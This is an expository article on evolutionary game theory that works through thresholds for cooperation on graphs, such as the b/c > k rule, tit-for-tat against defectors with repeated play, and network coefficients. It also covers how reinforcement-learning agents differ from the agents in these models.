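# Memory and conditional strategies in graph models of cooperation, and what carries over to learning agents

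## What graph models of cooperation assume and what learning agents do differently

Evolutionary graph theory is the mathematical study of how strategies spread through a population whose members interact only with their neighbors on a network. Its best-known results concern cooperation, in which an agent gives up something to help another. Agents who always help lose out to agents who never do when everyone interacts with everyone, but the helpers can sometimes win when each agent has only a few neighbors.

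Most graph models of cooperation give the agents no memory. Each agent either always helps or never helps, whatever the others do. Agents that learn from reward can often observe some of what a neighbor did before and respond to it. When such agents cooperate on a network, the cause may be the shape of the network, or it may be that the same partners meet repeatedly and respond to each other's past actions.

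### The donation game on a graph

The standard game in this field is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a defector does nothing. If b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because an agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever its partner does, yet both agents earn more when both cooperate than when both defect.

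In a graph model, agents sit on the nodes and an edge joins any two who play each other. An agent's degree, k, is its number of neighbors, which is 2 on a ring and 4 on a square lattice. Each agent plays all its neighbors and adds up the payoffs, so a cooperator with i cooperating neighbors earns bi − ck, and a defector with j cooperating neighbors earns bj. In the basic model, each agent either always cooperates (ALLC) or always defects (ALLD). Both strategies are unconditional, meaning that nothing that happened earlier affects them.

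An update rule determines how strategies spread. Under death-birth updating, a random agent dies and a copy of one of its neighbors fills the empty site, with higher-payoff neighbors more likely to be copied. Under birth-death updating, an agent reproduces, with odds that rise with its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random neighbor. Deaths and births can also represent changes in behavior. For example, a person who drops an old habit and adopts a neighbor's, preferring successful neighbors, is following the death-birth rule. *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014) describes several other rules, including imitation updating, in which an agent may keep its own strategy or copy a neighbor's, with higher-payoff strategies more likely to be chosen.

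The theory also relies on weak selection, the assumption that payoffs only slightly change an agent's chance of being copied. One common form sets an agent's fitness to 1 plus a small number times its payoff. If the small number is 0.01, an agent whose payoff is 1 higher than its rival's wins an otherwise even contest about 50.2 percent of the time. Modelers justify the assumption biologically by noting that many things besides the game affect an agent's success. They also use it because small departures from pure chance are much easier to calculate.

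Pure chance is also the baseline for judging selection. Without selection, a single newcomer's strategy takes over a population of N agents with probability 1/N. Selection "favors" cooperation if a lone cooperator's strategy takes over a population of defectors with a higher probability than that. This is a modest standard, since a probability slightly over 1 percent is enough in a population of 100.

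### Why few neighbors help unconditional cooperators

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues found in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006) that selection favors unconditional cooperators when b/c, the ratio of a cooperative act's benefit to its cost, exceeds k, the average number of neighbors. The result holds for death-birth updating, weak selection and a population much larger than k. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favors cooperators on a ring (k = 2) but not on a square lattice (k = 4).

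A ring is the easiest place to see why. Suppose a long run of cooperators borders a long run of defectors, and look at the six sites around the border:

| Site | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Cooperating neighbors | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The defector at site 4 earns three times as much as the cooperator beside it, but under death-birth updating the two never compete for the same site. If the agent at site 4 dies, the agents at sites 3 and 5 compete to replace it, with payoffs of 1 and 0. If the agent at site 3 dies, the agents at sites 2 and 4 compete, with payoffs of 4 and 3. The cooperator's payoff is higher by 1 in both cases. In general the difference is b − 2c, so the border tends to move into defector territory whenever b/c is greater than 2.

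Birth-death updating gives the opposite result on the same ring. The border moves only when site 3 reproduces into site 4 or site 4 reproduces into site 3, so the cooperator's payoff of 1 competes directly with the defector's payoff of 3. The defector's lead is always 2c, however large the benefit. Imitation updating falls in between. The defector at site 4 can now keep its own strategy, and its high payoff makes that more likely. This raises the threshold to k + 2, or 4 on a ring, so a ratio of 3 is no longer enough.

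(A lone cooperator on the ring earns −2 and starts at a disadvantage even under death-birth updating. In a large population the first few steps count for little against the many that follow.)

On graphs with more neighbors, clusters break up into shapes too varied to follow one by one. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore used pair approximation, a method that tracks only how often neighboring agents match. A recent review by Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, gives the key formula. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, the chance that a given neighbor of a cooperator also cooperates settles at

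(k − 2)x/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1).

On a graph with k = 4 where one agent in ten cooperates, a cooperator's neighbor has a 0.4 chance of being a cooperator, while a defector's neighbor has a chance of only about 0.07. This tendency of cooperators to meet cooperators more often than defectors do is called assortment. When a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty site, each has three other neighbors. On average, 1.2 of the cooperator's are cooperators, compared with 0.2 of the defector's. This difference of exactly one is the same for every k and every fraction x of cooperators. The cooperator therefore receives one extra benefit, b, but loses c for each of its k neighbors, so it has the higher payoff when b is greater than ck.

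In these models, neighbors are alike because strategies spread by copying into adjacent sites. Cooperation survives because cooperators sit next to other cooperators, a mechanism called network reciprocity. No agent recognizes or rewards cooperators, avoids defectors, or otherwise responds to past behavior.

In Allen and Nowak's general account, death-birth updating in effect compares a cooperator with agents two steps away, whereas birth-death updating compares it with its immediate neighbors, the agents it has been helping. They also prove an exact version of the rule for finite populations on unweighted graphs that look the same from every node. The threshold is then (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which for 100 agents on a square lattice is about 4.3 instead of 4.

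The rule works well when its assumptions hold. In simulations with 100 and 500 agents, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that b/c > k was necessary but not quite sufficient, and that the rule fit the larger population better. On irregular graphs, the average degree can replace k, though the fit is somewhat worse where degrees vary a lot. Wang and colleagues show that a lattice of 10,000 agents drifts quickly to a uniform state under weak selection. When selection is ten times stronger, cooperators and defectors coexist on the same lattice in shifting patterns that the simple formulas do not describe.

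### Direct reciprocity and strategies with memory

Direct reciprocity is a different route to cooperation that needs partners who meet again and respond to what the other did. The usual model gives each pair a continuation probability w, the chance that they play another round, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), or ten at w = 0.9. Two agents who cooperate throughout then expect a total of 20 each in the example game. A defector whose partner stops helping after the first betrayal gets 3 once and nothing afterwards.

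A strategy is conditional if its action depends on past actions. Three such strategies recur throughout this literature. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates first and then copies the partner's last action. Grim cooperates until the partner defects, then always defects. Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. TFT is a reactive-one strategy because it uses only the partner's last action. Grim and WSLS are memory-one strategies, which use the last actions of both players. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) lists what each strategy prescribes after every possible round. In the table below, the first letter of each outcome is the agent's own action and the second is its partner's.

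| Strategy | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | C | C | C | C |
| ALLD | D | D | D | D |
| TFT | C | D | C | D |
| Grim | C | D | D | D |
| WSLS | C | D | D | C |

The strategies differ in how they respond to mistakes. Suppose two TFT players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, the first then retaliates for that, and the two take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. Two Grim players never return to cooperating. Two WSLS players both defect in the next round and then, because they made the same choice, go back to cooperating. Murase and colleagues calculate that when errors are very rare, two TFT players cooperate half the time in the long run, two Grim players never do, and two WSLS players always do. However, ALLD exploits WSLS every second round, because WSLS keeps going back to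 cooperating.

In a population where everyone meets everyone, reciprocators such as TFT players can hold out against a few constant defectors if w is greater than c/b. *Direct reciprocity on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) presents this condition alongside the b/c > k rule, but the condition does not depend on the number of neighbors. In the example game, w need only exceed one third, which corresponds to an average of one and a half rounds.

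### One graph, two effects

A fixed graph groups similar agents, because strategies spread to adjacent sites, and makes the same pairs meet repeatedly, because its edges do not change. Memoryless agents can benefit only from the grouping. An ALLC agent, for example, cooperates with a defector at their hundredth meeting just as it did at their first. Agents with memory can benefit from both the grouping and the repetition, so counting how many of them cooperate does not show how much each effect contributes.

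If agents with memory play the example game on a square lattice and mostly cooperate, network reciprocity is a poor explanation, at least under the assumptions of the b/c > k rule, because b/c is 3 and k is 4. Repeated play is a good explanation if pairs can expect to meet more than once or twice. On a ring, where k is 2, both explanations predict cooperation, so observing it there doesn't help distinguish between them.

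Comparing cooperation across graphs with different numbers of neighbors, k, can be misleading because k can also affect how often each pair of agents meets. Suppose each agent plays 40 games, each with one neighbor drawn at random. With 4 neighbors it meets each of them about ten times, and with 20 neighbors about twice. Reciprocity alone could then produce more cooperation on sparser graphs. This particular problem goes away if every agent plays every neighbor in every round, as in most of the theory. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, matched learning agents with randomly drawn neighbors and found more cooperation on sparser graphs.

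Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, model agents that either always defect or cooperate reciprocally. A reciprocal cooperator who meets a defector stops playing with that neighbor for a few rounds and then tries again. From time to time, each agent forecasts its own income over the next few rounds under both strategies and picks the better one, without copying anyone else. Cooperation takes over once b/c passes a threshold, and in the simulations that threshold rises when the average degree doubles from 4 to 8. The rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues gives much the same pattern, but the cause is different. If the agents stop reciprocating, or look only one round ahead, cooperation collapses.

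Withdrawing from a defector is milder than retaliating, so it is not the same as tit-for-tat on a graph, though Dercole and colleagues argue that the exact form of reciprocity is not crucial. Whether or not the form matters, finding that cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) where agents have more neighbors is weak evidence about why they cooperate.

The confusion persists partly because researchers have mostly studied one mechanism at a time. Ohtsuki and colleagues studied unconditional strategies "as a logical first step" and left reciprocity on graphs for later. Research on repeated games has mostly assumed that everyone can meet everyone, as Sun, Su and Wang (2025) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*.

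### Three ways in which learners depart from the model

A learning agent can differ from the agents of the basic model in how it uses history, how it treats different neighbors, and what makes it change its behavior. Later sections cover each difference in turn.

How a learning agent can use history depends on what it observes. In reinforcement learning, where agents improve by trial and error, the information available before each choice is called the state. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) note in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that early studies often included only the agent's own previous action in the state. Such an agent cannot play tit-for-tat because it never sees what its partner did. The memory-one learners in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, by Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), observe both players' last actions,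 so they can play every strategy in the table above. An agent may therefore estimate the value of each action from thousands of rounds of experience and still be memoryless with respect to reciprocity, because it cannot respond to a neighbor who has just defected.

Agents vary in how much they can differentiate between neighbors. An ALLC agent helps every neighbor, and *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* (2016) describes using one strategy toward all neighbors as typical of network reciprocity models. A TFT player also has one rule, but it can help one neighbor and refuse another if it keeps a separate record for each. Sun and colleagues model such agents. A learner that receives its partner's identity as an input can develop a different rule for each neighbor. Son and colleagues give the example of an agent that cooperates unconditionally with some partners while exploiting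 others.

Some learners can do less than a TFT player. Those that must choose a single action for all their neighbors cannot refuse to help one defector without refusing everyone, and those that see only how many neighbors cooperated cannot tell which ones defected. Even when a player keeps a separate record for each partner, its games with different partners may interfere with each other. The theory of repeated games tacitly assumes that they do not. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (2018) drops that assumption, so that a defection by one partner can change how a player treats another. This makes cooperation harder to maintain, especially in densely connected groups.

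Perhaps the deepest difference is what makes an agent change its strategy. An imitator has to see its neighbors' payoffs, or at least who is doing well. A reward learner uses only its own rewards, and it constantly compares what it earns by cooperating with what it earns by defecting, which an imitator never does. On the ring above, the cooperator at site 2 earns 4, more than any defector in the table, so an imitator there would have no reason to switch. But a reward learner at that site would earn 6 if it tried defecting while its neighbors kept cooperating. Any cooperator on the graph can gain this way against memoryless neighbors, because by defecting it saves c on each of its k edges and, for the moment, loses nothing.

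The rule b/c > k has no obvious counterpart for a reward learner without memory. The rule depends on copying both to make neighbors alike and to let a cooperator's success spread, and a reward learner does not copy its neighbors. Geng and colleagues make the general point that a mechanism that works under reproduction or imitation may fail among individuals who learn from their own experience. In their analysis of the one-shot donation game, mutual defection is the only outcome in which each learner's action is the best reply to the other's.

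People seem to fall somewhere between the two. Zheng and colleagues cite behavioral experiments in which imitation accounts for about 62 percent of strategic choices, and others in which people often respond to what their neighbors do rather than what they earn.

Ohtsuki and Nowak change only one of these features, memory. Their agents play a repeated game with every neighbor and respond to defection by defecting, but strategies still spread by copying, under the same update rules as before.

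## Tit-for-tat against constant defection on a graph

Ohtsuki and Nowak's model has two strategies. Defectors always defect (ALLD). Reciprocators cooperate with each neighbor in the first round and continue until that neighbor defects. Reciprocators can play either tit-for-tat or Grim, since the two behave identically here as long as nobody makes a mistake.

This model reduces to the b/c > k rule when partners play only one round, and to the condition w > c/b when everyone can meet everyone. For cases in between, it gives the combined effect of repetition and the graph.

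### Payoffs when partners meet again

Over a whole repeated game, the agent named in each row can expect to earn:

| | against a reciprocator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | (b − c)/(1 − w) | −c |
| Defector | b | 0 |

Two reciprocators each earn b − c per round for an expected 1/(1 − w) rounds. When a reciprocator meets a defector, the reciprocator loses c and the defector gains b in the first round, and neither helps the other after that.

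Repetition raises only the payoff that reciprocators earn from each other. In the example game (b = 3, c = 1) at w = 0.9, an agent facing a reciprocator earns 20 by reciprocating and only 3 by defecting, while an agent facing a defector still loses 1 by reciprocating. The better strategy therefore depends on how common each one is. In a well-mixed population, where all agents are equally likely to meet each other, reciprocators do better on average than defectors once they make up more than 1/18 of the population.

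Reciprocators can succeed in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, they are stable if a small fraction of defectors cannot spread among them. In a well-mixed population, this requires (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, or b/c > 1/w, which is the condition w > c/b from the previous section.

Stability does not explain how reciprocators become common in the first place. For that, one can ask whether selection favors a single reciprocator, by the 1/N standard of the previous section. Ohtsuki and Nowak use a shortcut called the one-third rule. In a large well-mixed population under weak selection, selection favors a newcomer if its strategy would earn more than the resident one when it made up a third of the population. A reciprocator would then meet two defectors for every reciprocator, so the condition is

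(b − c)/(1 − w) − 2c > b,

which simplifies to b/c > (3 − 2w)/w. At w = 0.5 the ratio must exceed 4, whereas stability requires only 2.

Finally, reciprocators dominate if selection favors them at every frequency. This is impossible in a well-mixed population, where a very rare reciprocator meets almost only defectors and loses c to each of them.

### The correction that the graph adds

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, found a compact way to extend such results to graphs. The replicator equation is the standard description of selection in a large well-mixed population. In it, a strategy's share grows when its average payoff is above the population's average. Ohtsuki and Nowak showed that the same equation, with adjusted payoffs, describes selection on a regular graph, where every agent has k neighbors. The result assumes weak selection, a large population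 and at least three neighbors per agent.

Let a11 be what a reciprocator earns against a reciprocator, a12 what it earns against a defector, a21 what a defector earns against a reciprocator, and a22 what two defectors earn. The adjustment adds a term H to a12 and subtracts the same H from a21:

| | against a reciprocator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | a11 | a12 + H |
| Defector | a21 − H | a22 |

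H measures the advantage that reciprocators get from competing locally. One strategy gains from local competition exactly what the other loses, so H appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Payoffs between agents using the same strategy do not change.

The size of H depends on the update rule. For death-birth updating,

H = [(k + 1)a11 + a12 − a21 − (k + 1)a22] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)],

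and for birth-death updating,

H = (a11 + a12 − a21 − a22) / (k − 2).

Putting in the payoffs of the repeated game makes the two easier to compare:

- Death-birth: H = [(b − c)/(1 − w) − (b + c)/(k + 1)] / (k − 2)
- Birth-death: H = [(b − c)/(1 − w) − (b + c)] / (k − 2)

The first term in the brackets is what reciprocators earn from each other. It helps them because neighbors on a graph tend to be alike. The second comes from mixed pairs, in which the reciprocator loses c while the defector gains b. This puts the reciprocator b + c behind a neighbor that may be competing with it for space. Birth-death updating counts that loss in full. Death-birth updating divides it by k + 1, because the agents that compete for an empty site are usually not each other's neighbors. (Imitation updating lies in between and multiplies b + c by 3/(k + 3). Under a fourth rule, pairwise comparison, an agent compares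 its payoff with that of one random neighbor, and H is the same as for birth-death.)

As k grows, H shrinks toward zero under every rule, and the graph comes to resemble a well-mixed population.

### Recovering the rule for one-shot games

With w = 0, partners play only once and reciprocators are unconditional cooperators. A defector then earns c more than a cooperator against either type of opponent. Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, call this property equal gains from switching. It makes the standards of success coincide, because the graph must offset the same disadvantage, c, whether cooperators are rare or common. Cooperators therefore win by every standard if H > c and by none if H < c.

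Under death-birth updating, H > c means

b − c − (b + c)/(k + 1) > (k − 2)c.

Multiplying both sides by k + 1 and collecting terms gives

kb − (k + 2)c > (k² − k − 2)c,

and therefore kb > k²c, or b/c > k. This is the rule from the previous section. Under birth-death updating with w = 0, H equals −2c/(k − 2). That is negative for any b, so unconditional cooperators never win.

### Ten neighbors, worked by hand

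For repeated games, the one-third rule applies to the adjusted payoffs. Selection favors a single reciprocator if

(b − c)/(1 − w) + 3H > b + 2c.

Take a graph with k = 10 and death-birth updating, and set c = 1 so that b is the benefit-to-cost ratio. At w = 0.5, two reciprocators earn 2(b − 1) from each other, and

H = [2(b − 1) − (b + 1)/11] / 8 = (21b − 23)/88.

The condition becomes

2(b − 1) + 3(21b − 23)/88 > b + 2.

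Multiplying by 88 and collecting terms gives 151b > 421, so b must exceed 2.79. At w = 0.9, two reciprocators earn 10(b − 1), and the same steps give 1119b > 1389, or b > 1.24.

The table compares these thresholds with the corresponding ones for birth-death updating and for a well-mixed population.

| w | Expected rounds | Death-birth, k = 10 | Birth-death, k = 10 | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
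| 0 | 1 | 10 | never | never |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 7.21 | 25.55 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.79 | 3.73 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.33 |

The update rule determines whether cooperation can succeed at w = 0, but at w = 0.9 it changes the threshold by only 0.06, and removing the graph raises the threshold by less than 0.1. The number of neighbors also matters much less at w = 0.9. Under death-birth updating, going from 3 neighbors to 100 raises the threshold from 3 to 100 in the one-shot game, but only from 1.12 to 1.32 at w = 0.9.

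The update rule matters less as w grows. In the formulas for H, a given game and graph always have a larger H under death-birth than under birth-death, and the gap does not depend on w. With b = 3, c = 1 and k = 10, the gap is about 0.45. In a single round this is enough to change the sign of H, which is 0.20 under death-birth and −0.25 under birth-death. At w = 0.9, H is 2.45 under death-birth and 2 under birth-death, and the gap is small compared with the 20 that reciprocators earn from each other.

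The graph can also add little, because the ratio b/c is always above 1 and ten rounds without any graph already lower the threshold to 1.33. Sparse connections can still matter for a game whose ratio lies between 1 and 1.33, but they are unnecessary for the example game, whose ratio is 3.

The two effects depend on each other most in short relationships. With ten neighbors and an average of two rounds, the graph alone would require a ratio above 10, and repetition alone would require one above 4. Together they lower the threshold to 2.79 under death-birth updating and 3.73 under birth-death updating, so a ratio of 3 is enough only under death-birth updating.

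### What happens at the edge of a cluster

The graph does not always help reciprocators. With w = 0.5, reciprocators are stable in a well-mixed population if b/c exceeds 2. On a graph where each individual has three neighbors, b/c must exceed 2.5 under birth-death updating.

A picture from Ohtsuki and Nowak's *Evolutionary stability on graphs* helps explain this. Under weak selection, copying arranges neighbors into small clusters long before the overall share of either strategy changes much. A rare strategy then behaves roughly like a thin line of agents surrounded by the other strategy. The agent at the tip of the line has one neighbor of its own kind and k − 1 of the other. The rare strategy spreads if the tip is more likely to advance than to retreat.

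Suppose the line consists of defectors and the sea of reciprocators. Under birth-death updating, the contest is between the defector at the tip and a reciprocator next to it. The defector collects b from each of k − 1 reciprocators. The reciprocator has k − 1 good relationships but has also lost c to the defector. Dividing both totals by k − 1 shows that the reciprocators hold out if

(b − c)/(1 − w) − c/(k − 1) > b.

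In a large well-mixed population, the condition is the same but without the term c/(k − 1). A rare defector there competes mostly with reciprocators it has never met, whereas on the graph it competes with one it has just exploited. With k = 3 and w = 0.5, the condition on the graph is 2(b − c) − c/2 > b, which gives the threshold of 2.5. The extra term shrinks as the number of neighbors grows, and with k = 10 the threshold is 2.11.

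Death-birth updating has the opposite effect. When a reciprocator beside the tip dies, the defector competes for the site with reciprocators it has not exploited. Each of these reciprocators earns from k reciprocating neighbors, while the defector has only k − 1 to exploit. With k = 3 and w = 0.5, this lowers the stability threshold to 1.55, compared with 2 in a well-mixed population.

The same picture explains how reciprocators can dominate. Let the line now consist of reciprocators in a sea of defectors. The reciprocator at the tip has a lasting relationship with the one behind it and loses c to each of its k − 1 defecting neighbors. A defector beside it collects b once. Under birth-death updating, the line advances if

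(b − c)/(1 − w) > b + (k − 1)c.

To outperform a competing defector, a tit-for-tat player must gain enough from one reciprocating neighbor to offset its first-round losses to all its other neighbors and the b that the defector received. It can do so if the two reciprocators play enough rounds. On a graph, even a very rare reciprocator tends to have one such neighbor because strategies spread to adjacent sites, whereas in a well-mixed population it has none.

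This condition also limits the claim that the number of neighbors hardly matters in long relationships, because the number still affects whether reciprocators can grow from any starting share, however small. To dominate in this way at w = 0.9, they need a ratio of 1.15 under death-birth or 1.33 under birth-death when k = 3, and 10.81 or 12.11 when k = 100.

### The example game on a square lattice

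Unconditional cooperators fail in this game on a square lattice. For reciprocators, the formulas give the following minimum numbers of expected rounds.

| | No graph | Birth-death | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocators are stable | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| Selection favors a single reciprocator | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.24 |
| Reciprocators dominate | never | 3 | 1.4 |

Under death-birth updating, an average of just over 1.4 rounds is enough for all three. At that average, about 70 percent of pairs meet only once, so the one-shot rule is a poor guide even when repetition is rare, at least if b/c is not far below k.

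Compared with a well-mixed population, birth-death updating makes stability harder to achieve but makes it easier for a single reciprocator to succeed. This is because it helps whichever strategy is risk-dominant, meaning the one that earns more in an even mix of the two. Reciprocators are risk-dominant when a11 + a12 is greater than a21 + a22, which is also when H is positive under this rule. This condition is equivalent to b/c > (2 − w)/w, or a ratio above 3 at w = 0.5. Stability requires a lower ratio than this, so near the stability threshold H is negative and the graph hurts reciprocators. A single reciprocator needs a higher ratio to succeed, and near that threshold H is positive and the graph helps.

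Under birth-death updating, the graph does not change the risk-dominance threshold. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* extends this result to graphs whose connections can differ in strength, as long as every agent's connection strengths add up to the same total. Under weak selection, the structure of such a graph does not affect which of two strategies birth-death updating favors, though population size has a small effect.

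### Earlier simulations on rings and lattices

A decade before this analysis, Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa placed tit-for-tat players and constant defectors on lattices in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population* (1997), without assuming weak selection. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. Agents with low total payoffs die sooner, and a copy of a randomly chosen neighbor fills the empty site. Under the death-birth rule discussed above, payoffs instead affect who fills the site.

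On a ring of 500 agents, defectors took over when w was below 0.6 and tit-for-tat took over when w was above 0.6, whether tit-for-tat players started as 10 percent or 90 percent of the population. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, tit-for-tat players can resist defectors when w is above 0.5, but they can never spread when they are very rare.

The threshold of 0.6 follows from the payoffs at the border between two clusters, where each agent has one neighbor of each kind. Against its own kind, the tit-for-tat player earns 3 per round and the defector earns 1. When they play each other, the defector earns 5 in the first round and the tit-for-tat player earns nothing, and afterwards both earn the same. The tit-for-tat player's lead of 2 per round offsets that 5 after 2.5 rounds, which corresponds to w = 0.6.

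On a two-dimensional lattice where each agent had eight neighbors, tit-for-tat's starting share also mattered. Pair approximation predicted that defectors would always win up to w = 0.49 and tit-for-tat would always win from 0.77. In simulations with 10,000 agents at w = 0.6, tit-for-tat won all 50 runs when it made up 70 or 90 percent of the starting population, and defectors won when it made up 50 percent or less. Nakamaru and colleagues note that this dependence on the starting share should vanish on an infinitely large lattice, because each strategy would by chance form large clusters somewhere and the movement of the borders between them would decide which strategy won.

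They concluded that a lattice helps tit-for-tat when the strategy is rare, because neighbors come to be alike, and hinders it when it is common, because a player can gain by harming a neighbor whose death opens up a site for the player's own strategy. They call this second effect spite. Ohtsuki and Nowak later found the same mixed pattern under birth-death updating. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* shows that, under weak selection, the condition for one strategy to be favored over another is the same whether payoffs affect who reproduces first, as in birth-death updating, or who dies first, as in the 1997 model.

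In a 1998 follow-up by Nakamaru, Nogami and Iwasa, payoffs affect who fills the empty site, as they do under death-birth updating. According to Ohtsuki and Nowak, that version was more favorable to cooperation. They also point out that their thresholds are hard to compare numerically with the earlier ones, because the earlier models used stronger selection.

### Limits of the two-strategy model

The formula for H comes from pair approximation, which is exact only on an infinite graph without loops. *Evolutionary stability on graphs* tested it in simulations of 10,000 agents, starting with 100 invaders and running for five generations. These tests used simple one-shot payoffs and no reciprocators. The predictions were accurate on random graphs with three to six neighbors per agent. On lattices, they were very good for k = 3, fairly good for k = 4 and poor for k = 6. Short loops cause the errors,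 and the lattice with six neighbors has many triangles. The thresholds for the square lattice above are therefore approximate. Real social networks may depart further from the theory because a person's friends often know each other.

The assumption of weak selection is harder to satisfy in long games. At w = 0.9 in the example game, a reciprocator with ten reciprocating neighbors earns 200 in total. If fitness is 1 plus 0.01 times payoff, this agent has three times the fitness of one that earns nothing, so selection is not weak. The formulas apply only if each point of payoff affects fitness less as games get longer. Nakamaru and colleagues made a similar adjustment in their simulations, making this effect proportional to 1 − w.

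The continuation probability w also depends on how quickly agents change strategy. The payoffs assume that each pair finishes its repeated game before either agent switches. As Ohtsuki and Nowak note, a small w can represent a population whose agents change strategies after only a few interactions. In such a population, the graph matters a great deal even if the same two agents remain neighbors for years.

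The main model also leaves out mistakes, and a later section covers how they may multiply when an agent has many partners. It leaves out any third strategy too, which is perhaps the most important omission. In a population without defectors, agents who always cooperate would earn as much as reciprocators, so selection would not keep them from becoming common. Defectors could then exploit them round after round.

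## Thresholds when all short-memory strategies compete

Tit-for-tat is much less secure once some agents always cooperate. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) models a well-mixed population of 100 agents who occasionally make mistakes. A single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors with a probability of 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 expected by chance. Constant cooperators then replace tit-for-tat because they avoid its long runs of retaliation after mistakes, and defectors replace the constant cooperators. Defectors are the hardest to replace in this cycle, and in one example they made up the population about 62 percent of the time.

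Sun and colleagues study this kind of open competition on graphs. They include every strategy with a given memory length, rather than just two strategies, and calculate for any network the benefit-to-cost ratio at which selection starts to favor cooperation.

### The model

A deterministic reactive-one strategy has an opening move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection. Each can be C or D, which makes eight strategies. After the opening move, each strategy follows one of four rules: ALLC, ALLD, TFT or a perverse rule that does the opposite of the partner's last action. An ALLC or ALLD player here may open with the other action. A memory-one strategy has an opening move and a response to each of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, which makes 32 strategies, including Grim and WSLS. Stochastic strategies cooperate with some probability after each outcome.

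Each agent plays a separate repeated donation game with every neighbor. Its payoff is an average per round, so long games do not produce the large totals that made weak selection a less plausible assumption in the previous section.

The payoffs come from a Markov chain, a process in which the chances for the next step depend only on the current state. Here the states are the four joint outcomes, and the two players' strategies determine the chance of moving from each outcome to each of the others. If v is the long-run fraction of rounds with a given outcome, a player earns

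(b − c)v(CC) − c·v(CD) + b·v(DC).

When WSLS meets ALLD, the outcome alternates between CD and DD. With b = 3 and c = 1, the WSLS player loses an average of 0.5 per round and the defector gains 1.5. If one of two TFT players opens with defection, they alternate between CD and DC forever, and each earns an average of 1 per round. When the continuation probability w is below 1, early rounds count for more.

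From time to time, a random agent revises its strategy. Usually it copies a neighbor, as under death-birth updating, but occasionally it explores by adopting a random strategy from the whole set. The analysis assumes that exploration is so rare that each new strategy takes over or disappears before the next one arrives, so everyone uses the same strategy nearly all the time. The long-run cooperation rate is the average of how often each strategy cooperates with itself, weighted by the fraction of time that everyone uses it.

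Sun and colleagues say that cooperation "emerges" when this rate exceeds one half. Every strategy in the set has a mirror image with C and D swapped, so without selection the rate would be exactly one half. A higher rate means only that selection favors cooperation. Under weak selection the rate may be barely above one half, so emergence is as modest a standard as the 1/N standard for a single newcomer.

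### The network coefficient

The formula describes the graph with a single number, the network coefficient τ, which is the ratio b/c at which the graph starts to favor unconditional cooperators in one-shot games. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) showed how to calculate τ for any graph under weak selection and death-birth updating.

Their method traces strategies back in time. An agent got its strategy from a neighbor, who got it from another neighbor, and so on, so the strategy's history is a random walk on the graph. If the walks from two agents meet quickly, the agents probably have the same strategy. Let t1, t2 and t3 be the average meeting times for walks that start at the two ends of a random path of one, two or three steps. A cooperator competes with rivals two steps away, whose own neighbors are three steps away. Selection favors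 cooperation if

b(t3 − t1) > c·t2,

and therefore τ = t2/(t3 − t1). The left side reflects how much more help a cooperator gets from its neighbors than its rivals get from theirs. The right side reflects how much more often the cooperator pays the cost.

On a graph of 50 agents with ten neighbors each, t1 is 49, t2 is 48 and t3 is 52, so τ = 48/3 = 16. With 30 neighbors each, t3 falls to about 48.7, which is less than t1. A cooperator's neighbors are now slightly less likely to match it than a rival's neighbors are, partly because the cooperator may be one of the rival's neighbors. τ is then −144, and a negative τ means that selection never favors unconditional cooperation, however large the benefit.

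On any unweighted graph where all agents have the same number of neighbors, τ equals the exact threshold given earlier, (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which is negative when k exceeds half the population. On irregular graphs, the meeting times come from a system of linear equations. Allen and colleagues calculated τ for 1.3 million random graphs of 100 to 150 agents. It was positive for 71 percent of them, and every positive value was higher than the graph's average degree. Graphs with similar average degrees can still have very different values of τ. On a star, where every agent connects only to a central hub, t3 equals t1, so τ is infinite. Joining two large stars at their hubs lowers it to 2.5.

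### The threshold on a graph with memory

With conditional strategies, cooperation emerges when b/c exceeds

(Lτ + 1)/(τ + L),

provided that this value is above 1. The indicator L depends on the set of strategies, the continuation probability and the error rate, but not on the graph. For infinitely long games without errors, Sun and colleagues find that L is 5 for deterministic reactive-one strategies and 529/239, or about 2.21, for deterministic memory-one strategies.

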